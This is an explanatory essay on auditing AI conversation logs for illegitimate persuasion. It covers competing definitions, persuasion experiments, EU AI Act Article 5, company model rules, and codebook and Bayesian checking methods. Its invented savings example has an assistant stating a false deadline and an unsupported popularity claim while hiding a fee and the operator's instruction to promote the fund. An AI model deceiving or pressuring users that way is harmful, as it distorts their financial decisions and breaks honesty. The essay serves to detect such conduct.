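# Which criteria for illegitimate persuasion can be checked from dialogue transcripts

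## What illegitimate persuasion means and what a transcript records

Illegitimate persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or choices by unfair means, such as a false deadline or a misplaced appeal to guilt. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as manipulation, in work on medical consent, advertising and politics. Conversational AI has made it a practical problem too. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point to the vast number of conversations between people and AI systems that no human reviews. Anyone who audits the logs has to decide which conversations contain illegitimate persuasion, often with little evidence except the words.

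### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in principle resist. This includes rational persuasion (through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence) as well as manipulation. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, quote a narrower definition by the communication scholar O'Keefe, on which persuasion must be intentional and must succeed. The broader definition is easier for auditors to use, because they can rarely tell from a transcript what a speaker intended or whether the listener changed their mind. It helps to distinguish the attempt (what the speaker did to influence the user) from the effect (what changed in the user's beliefs or actions).

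El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation as output that is likely to convince people, that exploits their cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, and that is therefore likely to degrade their decision-making. An older definition by the philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also requires the influence to be intentional and covert. El-Sayed and colleagues omit both conditions from their definition for AI outputs, so an auditor does not have to determine what a language model intends.

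Deception means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, and note that a speaker can manipulate someone by playing on their emotions without causing any false belief.

Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. In a text conversation, that would usually mean a conditional threat, such as "do this, or I will do that."

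These definitions leave plenty of room for dispute over particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people might call manipulative, including exaggerating the advantages of an option, nagging, heightening a fear and making someone doubt their own judgement. For an auditor, a tactic is a recognisable move in the speaker's words, but the same move can be fair in one setting and unfair in another. The encyclopedia suggests, for example, that making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulation if the plan is seriously immoral.

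Ordinary people also sort tactics differently from philosophers. Muir and colleagues asked 164 people in the UK to rate 42 influence techniques on how covert they were, how much choice they left, how well they would work and how much harm they could do. Following the philosophical literature, the researchers had predicted that people would see manipulative and coercive techniques as the covert ones. Instead, participants saw persuasive techniques as covert and low in harm, and manipulative or coercive techniques as overt and high in harm. Friendliness and humour, for instance, can hide a speaker's aim. Participants rated techniques rather than conversations they had just had, so the result may not carry over to live exchanges. Still, it suggests caution about asking raters to mark whatever feels manipulative in a set of logs.

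"Illegitimate" describes the process of persuasion, not its outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded by good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, who could not have known that the child was allergic to an ingredient. The persuasion was fair even though the outcome was harmful. Conversely, a speaker who lies about an investment has persuaded illegitimately even if the investment does well.

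### Four proposed criteria

A criterion is a proposed condition that makes an act of persuasion illegitimate. Four of them recur in the debate:

- Bypassing reason: persuasion is illegitimate if it changes a belief or a choice without engaging the person's own deliberation.
- No new evidence: it is illegitimate if it moves the person without supplying any relevant fact or reason that they did not already have.
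- Exploiting biases: it is illegitimate if it works by triggering a predictable error of judgement, for example one that comes from weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain.
- Departure from a neutral interlocutor: it is illegitimate if it moves the person further than a conversation with someone who had no side to promote would have done. An estimate of what the same kind of person would have come to believe after such a conversation is a neutral comparison.

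The criteria overlap, but persuasion can be illegitimate by one and not by another. A speaker who mentions only the true facts that suit them supplies new evidence, but could still shift a listener's views much further than a neutral conversation would have.

### What a transcript holds and what it lacks

A transcript records only the words of a conversation, in order. Some logs also include the time of each message, and timing matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people held text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader. Elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared.

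A transcript doesn't record much of what the four criteria refer to. It omits what the user already knew, so an auditor can see that the assistant stated a fact but usually can't tell whether it was new to the user. It also omits the user's thinking, except for what the user writes down. Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether claims are false. Hackenburg and colleagues checked persuaders' claims and found that the share of false ones had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' later ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up. A transcript in which no user complains may therefore still contain many false claims.

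A transcript also omits the speaker's aim unless the speaker states it. An AI system's aim often comes from instructions that its operator (the company or person deploying it) writes in advance and the user never sees. A concealed aim is a goal that the speaker pursues in the conversation without disclosing it to the user.

A transcript also ends when the conversation does, so it does not record what the user did next. Even a good measure of the user's beliefs would not show this. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. But across the models and persuasion strategies compared, the size of the effect on attitudes was unrelated to the size of the effect on behaviour.

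### Three grades of checkable

Whether an auditor can check a criterion depends on what they have besides the transcript, and three grades cover the possibilities.

1. Checkable from the transcript alone: the words, their order and any timestamps are enough.
2. Checkable with linked records: the auditor also needs material that they can join to the transcript without questioning the user, such as the system's instructions, reference facts or other conversations.
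3. Checkable only with added measurement: someone has to collect new data on purpose, through a belief survey, a randomised trial or a follow-up interview.

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues contain all three. An automated procedure extracted the factual claims from each persuader's messages, which requires only the transcript. It then searched the web to check whether those claims were true, which requires reference facts. The researchers had to ask participants for their views before and after the conversation to learn whether anyone had changed their mind.

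The grades describe what material a check needs, not how well it works. Reading a transcript for appeals to guilt is a first-grade check, but two careful readers may still disagree on half the cases. The grade can also depend on who is auditing. A company can look up the instructions it gave its own assistant, but an outside researcher with donated logs may not be able to get them.

### How far AI systems move opinions

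Evidence that these systems change people's minds has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's own research, covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants.

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, is the most demanding test so far. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A person's belief shift is the second rating minus the first. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers measured every effect against that group.

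Across the first two experiments, AI moved attitudes by 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The human figures were all lower. Those in the first four rows below pool all three attitude experiments. Those for the coached debaters pool only the first two, and the lead of 4.1 points is over the AI systems in the second experiment, the one in which the coached debaters took part:

| Persuader | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
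|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople who won through a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

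Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered the follow-up, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

None of these figures separates fair persuasion from unfair. The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade by providing information, a seemingly fair method, and the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's beliefs shifted. But the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. A large belief shift can therefore follow either honest information or confidently stated errors, and someone has to read the conversation to find out which.

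A speaker can also persuade without being told to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that talking with an AI shifted people's opinions even when the researchers had not instructed it to take a side.

Tadepalli (2026) makes a serious case for calm in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepting that AI systems are extremely persuasive in studies but arguing that there is no evidence of matching effects in real-world use. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a sustained, paid 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a survey. Ordinary logs won't resolve the disagreement by themselves, because nobody asks users what they believe before and after a conversation.

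### A conversation about savings

In an invented example, a user writes to an AI assistant, "I have some savings in the bank. Should I move them into the fund?" The assistant replies, "The fund has returned 9% a year for the past five years. Most people your age have already moved their savings into it. The offer closes on Friday." The user answers, "You know better than me."

The transcript ends there, and the following facts lie outside it. The 9% figure is true, and the user had not heard it before. Nothing supports the claim about people of the user's age. The offer does not close on Friday. The fund charges a yearly fee and the operator has told the assistant to promote the fund, but the assistant disclosed neither. In a survey, which ordinary logs lack, the user's confidence that moving the money was right rose from 40% before the conversation to 70% after it.

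An auditor would have to get these facts from different places:

| Fact | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant made three claims and the user then deferred to it | The transcript alone |
| The 9% return is true | The fund's published returns |
| Nothing supports the claim about people of the user's age | Figures on the fund's customers, or a search that turns up none |
| The offer does not close on Friday | The terms of the offer |
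| The assistant left out a yearly fee | The fund's list of charges |
| The operator told the assistant to promote the fund | The system's instructions |
| The return was news to the user | A question put to the user |
| The user's confidence rose from 40% to 70% | A survey before and after the conversation |
| The user did or did not move the money | Account records if the auditor can get them, otherwise a follow-up interview |

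The user's belief shifted by 30 points, but this can't be compared directly with the 13.9 points in the experiments to judge how persuasive the assistant was. The experimental figure is an average, from which the researchers subtracted the change they saw in people who chatted about something else. The 30 points are one user's total change, with nothing subtracted. The true return figure or the false deadline may account for all of it, and some might have come from spending a few minutes thinking about the question.

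## Choosing the standard and the unit to be judged

An auditor judging the savings conversation has to decide whose rules to apply and what to judge, and both choices can change the verdict. Anthropic's rules for its own models forbid a made-up deadline whether or not anyone acts on it. The EU's AI Act bans the same deadline only if the system has the aim or effect of distorting people's decisions and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

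### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists the practices the Act bans outright. Two of them are relevant to persuasion, and both bans have applied since February 2025.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion comes from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

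Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm apply too, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired the person's ability to decide.

"Purposefully" is hard to audit. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was adopted, proposed using the word to distinguish chance manipulation from a systematic pattern aimed at an outcome. An auditor would look for that pattern across many logs. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, a system can fall under the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate, for instance because it picked up manipulative techniques from its training data. The guidelines exclude persuasion that is open about its aims, accurate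 and respectful of people's autonomy.

The impaired decision is even harder to check, because it requires a comparison with what the person would otherwise have done. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law, whose test is how an average consumer would be likely to react, so a regulator may be able to argue the point without surveying anyone. To find out whether the savings user would have kept the money in the bank, an auditor would need to run a trial.

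Whether the savings case breaches Article 5 could well depend on whether the harm is significant. The guidelines include financial harm, but a modest yearly fee on a fund that has returned 9% a year may not be significant. The assistant could therefore have persuaded the user unfairly without its operator breaking Article 5.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment adds two prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, so they don't affect this kind of audit. The bans in (a) and (b) remain in force.

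### What the companies ask of their own models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organised around five values. The two that matter most for persuasion are honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model may take a side when asked to but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

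Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that applies quite directly to advice about savings. The model may raise facts or consequences that the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 version is still useful to auditors because its wording on manipulation is specific. In it, OpenAI (2025) barred the assistant from trying to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and listed psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples of steering.

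That rule has a gap, because the agenda in the savings conversation belongs to the operator. A separate section on objectivity covered some such cases. Where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself, the assistant was not to let third parties introduce omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. But objectivity was a default that developers could change, and people may not expect it from a fund company's own assistant. The unmentioned fee is therefore harder to judge under the 2025 wording than the deadline, which is false.

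The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is more explicit about method. It says Claude may change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and sound arguments, or making accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. Claude may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and operators can't instruct it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency. As a rule of thumb, the constitution adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

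*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against rules like these. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that publishing a rule doesn't guarantee compliance. OpenAI concedes, in a statement Constantin quotes, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

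The standards differ a good deal in what an auditor needs in order to apply them:

| Standard and element | What would settle it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a), technique | The words, the facts they misstate, and instructions or other logs that show a pattern | Linked records |
| Article 5(1)(a), impaired decision | A comparison with similar users who did not meet the technique | Added measurement |
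| Article 5(1)(b), exploited vulnerability | The user's own mention of age, illness or debt, or else an account profile | Transcript alone if the user mentions it, otherwise linked records |
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b), distorted behaviour | The system's instructions for the objective, a trial for the effect | Linked records or added measurement |
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b), significant harm | Product terms and the sum at stake for likely harm, account records or a follow-up for actual harm | Linked records or added measurement |
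| OpenAI (2025), steering towards an agenda | The system's instructions and the facts left out | Linked records |
| OpenAI (2025), manipulating the political views of a specific person or group | The user's request and the assistant's reply | Transcript alone |
| OpenAI (2026), strengthening people's ability to choose | A test of what users understand afterwards | Added measurement |
| Anthropic (2026), false urgency | The words and the terms of the offer | Linked records |
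| Anthropic (2026), exploiting weaknesses or biases | The words for the tactic, a trial for whether it worked through a bias | Transcript alone for the tactic, otherwise added measurement |

### From a single message to a whole system

The standard sometimes determines the unit to be judged. Article 5 applies to AI systems, so a single message is mainly evidence about the system that produced it. The company rules apply to how a model behaves in each reply.

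When the auditor can choose the unit, the running example shows what each one can miss. The false deadline appears in a single message. To know that the assistant never mentioned the fee, though, an auditor has to read the whole conversation, because the assistant could have mentioned it in a later message. It may also have explained the fee to the same user last week, which only the user's history would show. And if the system's logs contain "The offer closes on Friday" week after week, the auditor has good reason to doubt the deadline before looking up the terms.

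Some manipulation may not be visible in any one conversation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a recommender system can't make someone addicted in a single step, but a capable one could do so over many steps.

Larger units are also more likely to contain a false flag. If a check wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages and its errors are independent, a history of 100 innocent messages has a 63% chance of containing at least one false flag. It seems safest to label individual messages, reach a verdict on each conversation, and report rates for the system, without condemning a whole history because of one flag.

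### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation by four factors. A transcript by itself settles none of them.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram, which links the system's choices, the things those choices affect and the reward. If a path runs from a choice to the reward through the user's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. Few outside auditors know enough about the training to draw the diagram, and as of 2023 Carroll and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied the method to a language model. The fund operator's wish to sell gives the assistant an incentive in this sense only if training rewarded it for sales. The presence or absence of an incentive is also weak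 evidence about manipulation, since a system may never act on an incentive, and a model can manipulate without one by imitating manipulative text.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an influence if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This definition doesn't require a humanlike mind. One test they discuss counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and estimated that none would produce a better result. Applying this test requires access to the model's estimates. Another approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. An auditor could rerun the savings conversation with a simulated user who says that deadlines never sway them. If the assistant consistently switched to another form of pressure, that would look like planning. The reruns produce new data, so this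 approach counts as added measurement.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. A transcript shows whether the assistant disclosed its aim, but a user may have guessed it anyway. Asking the user is also unreliable, because people misunderstand how these systems work and the question can prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. In a survey by Muir and colleagues, people rated ordinary persuasive techniques as covert, which supports the warning.

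An auditor measuring harm has to decide what to compare the person with. The simplest choice is the person as they were before the conversation, but this treats any significant change as harmful, even though people change anyway, often for the better, as when they learn something from the news. The alternative is to estimate how the person would have changed without the system. The auditor then has to decide whether "without the system" means no advice or advice from somewhere else, and which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues expect those judgements to be politically fraught.

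### Attempt or effect

Two auditors could agree on all of this and still disagree about a false deadline that the user ignored, if one judges the attempt and the other judges its effect.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk assessment from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, illustrates the problem with judging persuasion by effect alone. It defines persuasion and manipulation together, as causing significant shifts in opinion through dialogue, "especially" by unfair or hidden means. It treats a significant shift as a sign of successful persuasion and manipulation, and its scoring counts any shift above zero as a success. In one test, ten AI models tried to reverse another language model's attitudes and succeeded in 82.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the persuader. The scores would have been the same if the persuaders had produced those shifts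 with sound arguments alone.

That rule would count good teaching as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. Its whole purpose is to change what students believe, and the students may well have asked for it.

The same confusion can affect remedies. Liu and colleagues trained models to hold their positions, which cut the average opinion shift of one 32-billion-parameter model by 49%. That drop could mean the model learned to resist tricks or that it became stubborn. The two benchmarks they name as checks on the model's general abilities cover coding and science questions, not whether it still gives way to a good argument.

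An effect-only rule can also miss manipulation that prevents a change. If a user is about to leave the fund but stays because the assistant invents an exit penalty, surveys before and after the conversation might show no shift.

Liu and colleagues are assessing how dangerous a model's persuasive ability could be, so it makes some sense for them to count every shift in belief. An auditor, however, has to judge whether particular conversations were fair. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) offers a better standard for that task. It defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, and uses belief shift only to measure the short-term effect.

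One reasonable objection to judging attempts alone is that it condemns clumsy words that persuade nobody. An assistant that writes "Don't miss out!" to someone who has already moved their savings has arguably made an attempt, and a strict auditor would count it alongside an elaborate lie. Thousands of such messages would make a system look far more harmful than it is, and a developer who trained the model to avoid every flag might produce one that never mentions real deadlines. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid part of the problem by requiring that manipulative output be likely to convince.

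Still, the attempt is the better thing to label in ordinary logs, because transcripts usually don't show whether it worked, and a lie that fails on one user may work on the next. The auditor can grade attempts by seriousness so that a stray slogan weighs less than a fabricated deadline. The report should present the results as counts of attempts, since testing whether they changed anyone's mind takes an experiment.

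### A codebook entry for false urgency

A codebook is the set of written instructions that raters follow when they label transcripts. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec contains a useful pattern for writing one: it often sets a compliant reply beside a violating reply to the same request, sometimes with a one-line reason. An entry for the deadline in the savings conversation could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Instruction to the rater |
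|---|---|
| Definition | The assistant presses the user to decide soon or by a set time, and the time limit is false or gives no real reason to hurry. |
| Unit | One message. Read the whole conversation first, in case the assistant corrects itself. |
| What counts | "The offer closes on Friday," when the terms set no closing date. "You need to act now," when the same terms will be available next month. |
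| What does not count | A true deadline stated plainly, such as the end of the tax year. Urgent advice with a sound reason, such as telling a fraud victim to ring the bank at once. |
| Borderline case | The offer does close on Friday, but the operator opens an identical one every Monday. Label this as false urgency, because a user who waits loses nothing. |
| Evidence | From the transcript, mark the message as "urgency, unverified". After checking the terms of the offer, change the label to "false urgency" or "true deadline". |
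| What to ignore | Whether the user gave in, and whether the operator supplied the deadline. Record both in separate fields. |

A rater who has only the savings transcript labels "The offer closes on Friday" as "urgency, unverified." A colleague who can check the offer's terms changes the label to "false urgency." That label would stay the same even if the user had replied, "I'll think about it in the spring."

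## Checking whether the speaker gave new and true evidence

The savings user became 30 points more confident after hearing three claims, and only the one about the fund's past return was true. Under the no-new-evidence criterion, a change of mind is suspect when nothing the speaker said gave the user more reason for it. Similarly, Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them.

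A salesperson can write "Don't miss out!" about a bad fund as easily as about a good one, so the phrase can't help a user tell them apart. If it makes the user more confident anyway, the increase has nothing to do with whether the fund suits them. A false claim has the same defect but is harder to spot because it looks like a reason. An auditor therefore has to check that the evidence was true as well as new.

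### From messages to a verdict

The auditor starts by writing down the conclusion that the speaker is urging on the user. In the savings conversation it is "I should move my savings into the fund." The check then has four steps:

1. Split the speaker's messages into single factual claims, leaving out greetings, advice and opinions.
2. Mark a claim as new if nobody has made it earlier in the conversation.
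3. Check whether the claim was true on the date of the conversation.
4. Judge whether the claim, if true, would make the conclusion more likely.

The results for the savings conversation look like this:

| Claim | New to the conversation | True | Bears on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund has returned 9% a year for five years | Yes | Yes | Yes, though past returns are a limited guide to future ones |
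| Most people the user's age have moved their savings into it | Yes | Nothing supports it | Slightly, since other savers may have had good reasons |
| The offer closes on Friday | Yes | No | Hardly, since a deadline is a reason to decide soon rather than to say yes |

Splitting and marking need only the transcript, but checking whether a claim is true needs linked records. In a simple case like this, judging whether a claim is relevant to the conclusion needs no further records, but it does require a little knowledge of savings.

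This assistant meets the literal criterion because it supplied a new, true and relevant fact, but so would any speaker who fabricated a deadline and also mentioned one real figure. The auditor therefore also has to ask whether the assistant's one good claim justifies a shift of 30 points.

### How far one fact should move someone

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 40% confidence is 0.4 divided by 0.6, or odds of 0.67. The rule is:

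odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the conclusion is false. If a message has a ratio of 1, it doesn't change the odds that the conclusion is true, so it contains no evidence about the conclusion.

Suppose 60% of the funds that would suit this user have returned at least 9% a year, and 40% of the unsuitable ones have too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5. The user started at 40%, which is odds of 0.67. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1, so the true claim justifies moving to 50%. The user moved to 70%, which is odds of 2.33 and would require a ratio of 3.5. On these figures, the evidence justifies 10 points of the 30-point increase and leaves 20 unexplained.

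We can multiply the ratios of a speaker's true claims only if each claim adds something the others don't. "The fund has returned 9% a year for five years" and "£10,000 invested five years ago is now worth about £15,400" state the same fact, so multiplying their ratios, 1.5 by 1.5, would count it twice. Double counting matters a lot for AI systems that make dozens of overlapping claims in one conversation.

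The weak point is the 60% and the 40%. No transcript contains such figures, so the auditor has to supply them or ask a specialist. Competent people could easily disagree:

| View of past returns | Suitable funds with such a record | Unsuitable funds with such a record | Ratio | Confidence justified | Points left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They reveal very little | 55% | 50% | 1.1 | 42% | 28 |
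| They are a modest guide | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 50% | 20 |
| They are a strong guide | 60% | 20% | 3 | 67% | 3 |

An auditor with the last view would see almost nothing wrong with the user's shift, while one with the first view would find nearly all of it unjustified, even if they agreed on every fact in the case.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), 45 annotators completed 149 assessments of transcripts in which a simulated listener revised its beliefs. They judged that the belief had moved in the right direction in 77% of cases after the first turn and 85% after the third. Their first-turn ratings of whether the size of the change was proportionate averaged 4.82, with a standard deviation of 1.65. That is quite a wide spread, though some of it must reflect differences between transcripts rather than between annotators.

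Asking a judge model (a language model that labels transcripts by a written codebook) for the ratios doesn't solve the problem. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested how language models revise the probability of convicting a defendant as evidence comes in. The models roughly followed Bayes' rule, but the probability fell sharply when weak evidence came after strong evidence, although the order shouldn't matter under the rule. Models still departed from the rule when the researchers told them to follow it. A judge model that reads a whole conversation might therefore underrate a strong claim because a weak one followed it. It is probably safer to ask for each claim's ratio separately and to repeat the process with the claims in a different order.

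It also isn't obvious whether the ratio should reflect what the auditor knows or what the user knows. The auditor knows that the offer doesn't close on Friday, but the user knows only that the assistant said it does. If the user has good grounds for trusting the assistant, its word is evidence to them, and a large shift may be reasonable. People do seem to take the source into account. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. Since the audit is meant to judge the speaker rather than the user, the ratio should reflect what the facts support.

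The confidence ratings are also rough. If each of the savings user's two ratings could be off by five points, the implied ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 (for a move from 45% to 65%) to 5.6 (from 35% to 75%). Asking for ratings during the conversation would help show when a shift happened, and *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes an experimental platform that does this. But it wouldn't separate the effects of the three claims about the fund, because the assistant made them all in one message.

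People's beliefs may also fail to explain what they do. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) compared two methods of persuasion in simulated dialogues. The simulated listeners accepted equally often with both methods, but with one of them their stated belief rose by only about 4 percentage points. In those dialogues, the calculation would show hardly any change in belief to explain.

Given these uncertainties, it is more useful for the auditor to start from the shift, work out what ratio it would require, and ask whether any competent person could defend that ratio. For the savings user, a ratio of 3.5 is high but arguable, while a ratio of 100 would be very hard to defend from a few sentences.

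### Fair persuasion that adds no evidence

Proving a theorem to a student is one of the fairest ways to persuade them, but it gives them no new evidence, because the theorem already followed from things they accepted. Bayes' rule in its usual form describes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what they know. People haven't done this, so they can learn a great deal without receiving any new facts.

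Reminders and questions can also change someone's mind without adding new evidence. Suppose the savings user had mentioned an overdraft that costs 19% a year, and the assistant had replied, "How does that compare with the fund's return?" The question contains no factual claim, but it could turn the user against the fund in seconds. That change would be justified, because paying off the overdraft would save them more than the fund has been earning. An auditor who applied the criterion literally would still treat the question as suspect.

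It therefore seems better to widen the criterion so that a speaker can give the user more reason by supplying evidence or by helping them use the evidence they have. The auditor can often check such help from the transcript by redoing a calculation or comparing a reminder with what the user wrote earlier. Questions are harder to check because some, such as "Won't you regret missing out?", may not help the user reason. One workable test is whether an honest answer would bear on the conclusion. The cost of the overdraft clearly does, while a prediction of regret mostly assumes that the fund is a good choice. Checking whether the user responded to reasons needs separate tests.

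Neither a lack nor an abundance of new facts shows whether persuasion was fair, and there is a lot of experimental evidence on this.

### Persuading with large numbers of claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the subject. It was a forerunner of the 2026 experiments with debaters. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part. Most talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them to take one side on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, supplying facts and evidence, or simply being as persuasive as possible.

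Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the participant's own views before arguing both did worse than the simple instruction.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract the checkable claims that the models had made to people, and found 466,769 in 668,823 messages. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and gave a brief justification with links to any sources it used.

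The researchers tested this procedure by giving 198 of the messages to two professional fact-checkers. The human and automated figures had a correlation of 0.87 for the number of claims in a message and 0.84 for their accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. These are good results, but a model that scored every message 20 points too high would have had the same correlation. The researchers also chose messages that ranged evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to get than on ordinary logs, where most claims may well be true. Finally, the figures compare averages for whole messages, so they don't show how often the model wrongly marks a single claim as false.

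Strategies that led to more claims also moved opinions further, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested. But they randomised the strategies rather than the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy messages, such as an air of authority, could explain part of this relationship.

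The later experiments with debaters are compatible with the earlier result. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain in how persuasive they were. The 54% increase was only about 1.6 extra claims. At 0.3 points each, those would have added about half a point, which is well within the study's margin of error.

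In the 2025 study, 81% of the claims scored above 50 for accuracy, but the share tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When told to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Otherwise it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The researchers also used a statistical model to identify the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy. Conversations in those conditions averaged 22 claims, of which about 30% were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

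The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, suggests that models which make a great many claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material.

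An auditor who looked only for new claims would clear nearly all of these conversations, but flagging every conversation with an inaccurate claim would be too strict. If 16% of claims are inaccurate and the errors are independent, a conversation with five or six claims has about a 62% chance of containing at least one error. With 22 claims and a 30% error rate, at least one error is practically certain. The auditor therefore has to look at which claims are false and how much the conclusion depends on them, since a wrong date in a history of the fund matters much less than an invented deadline.

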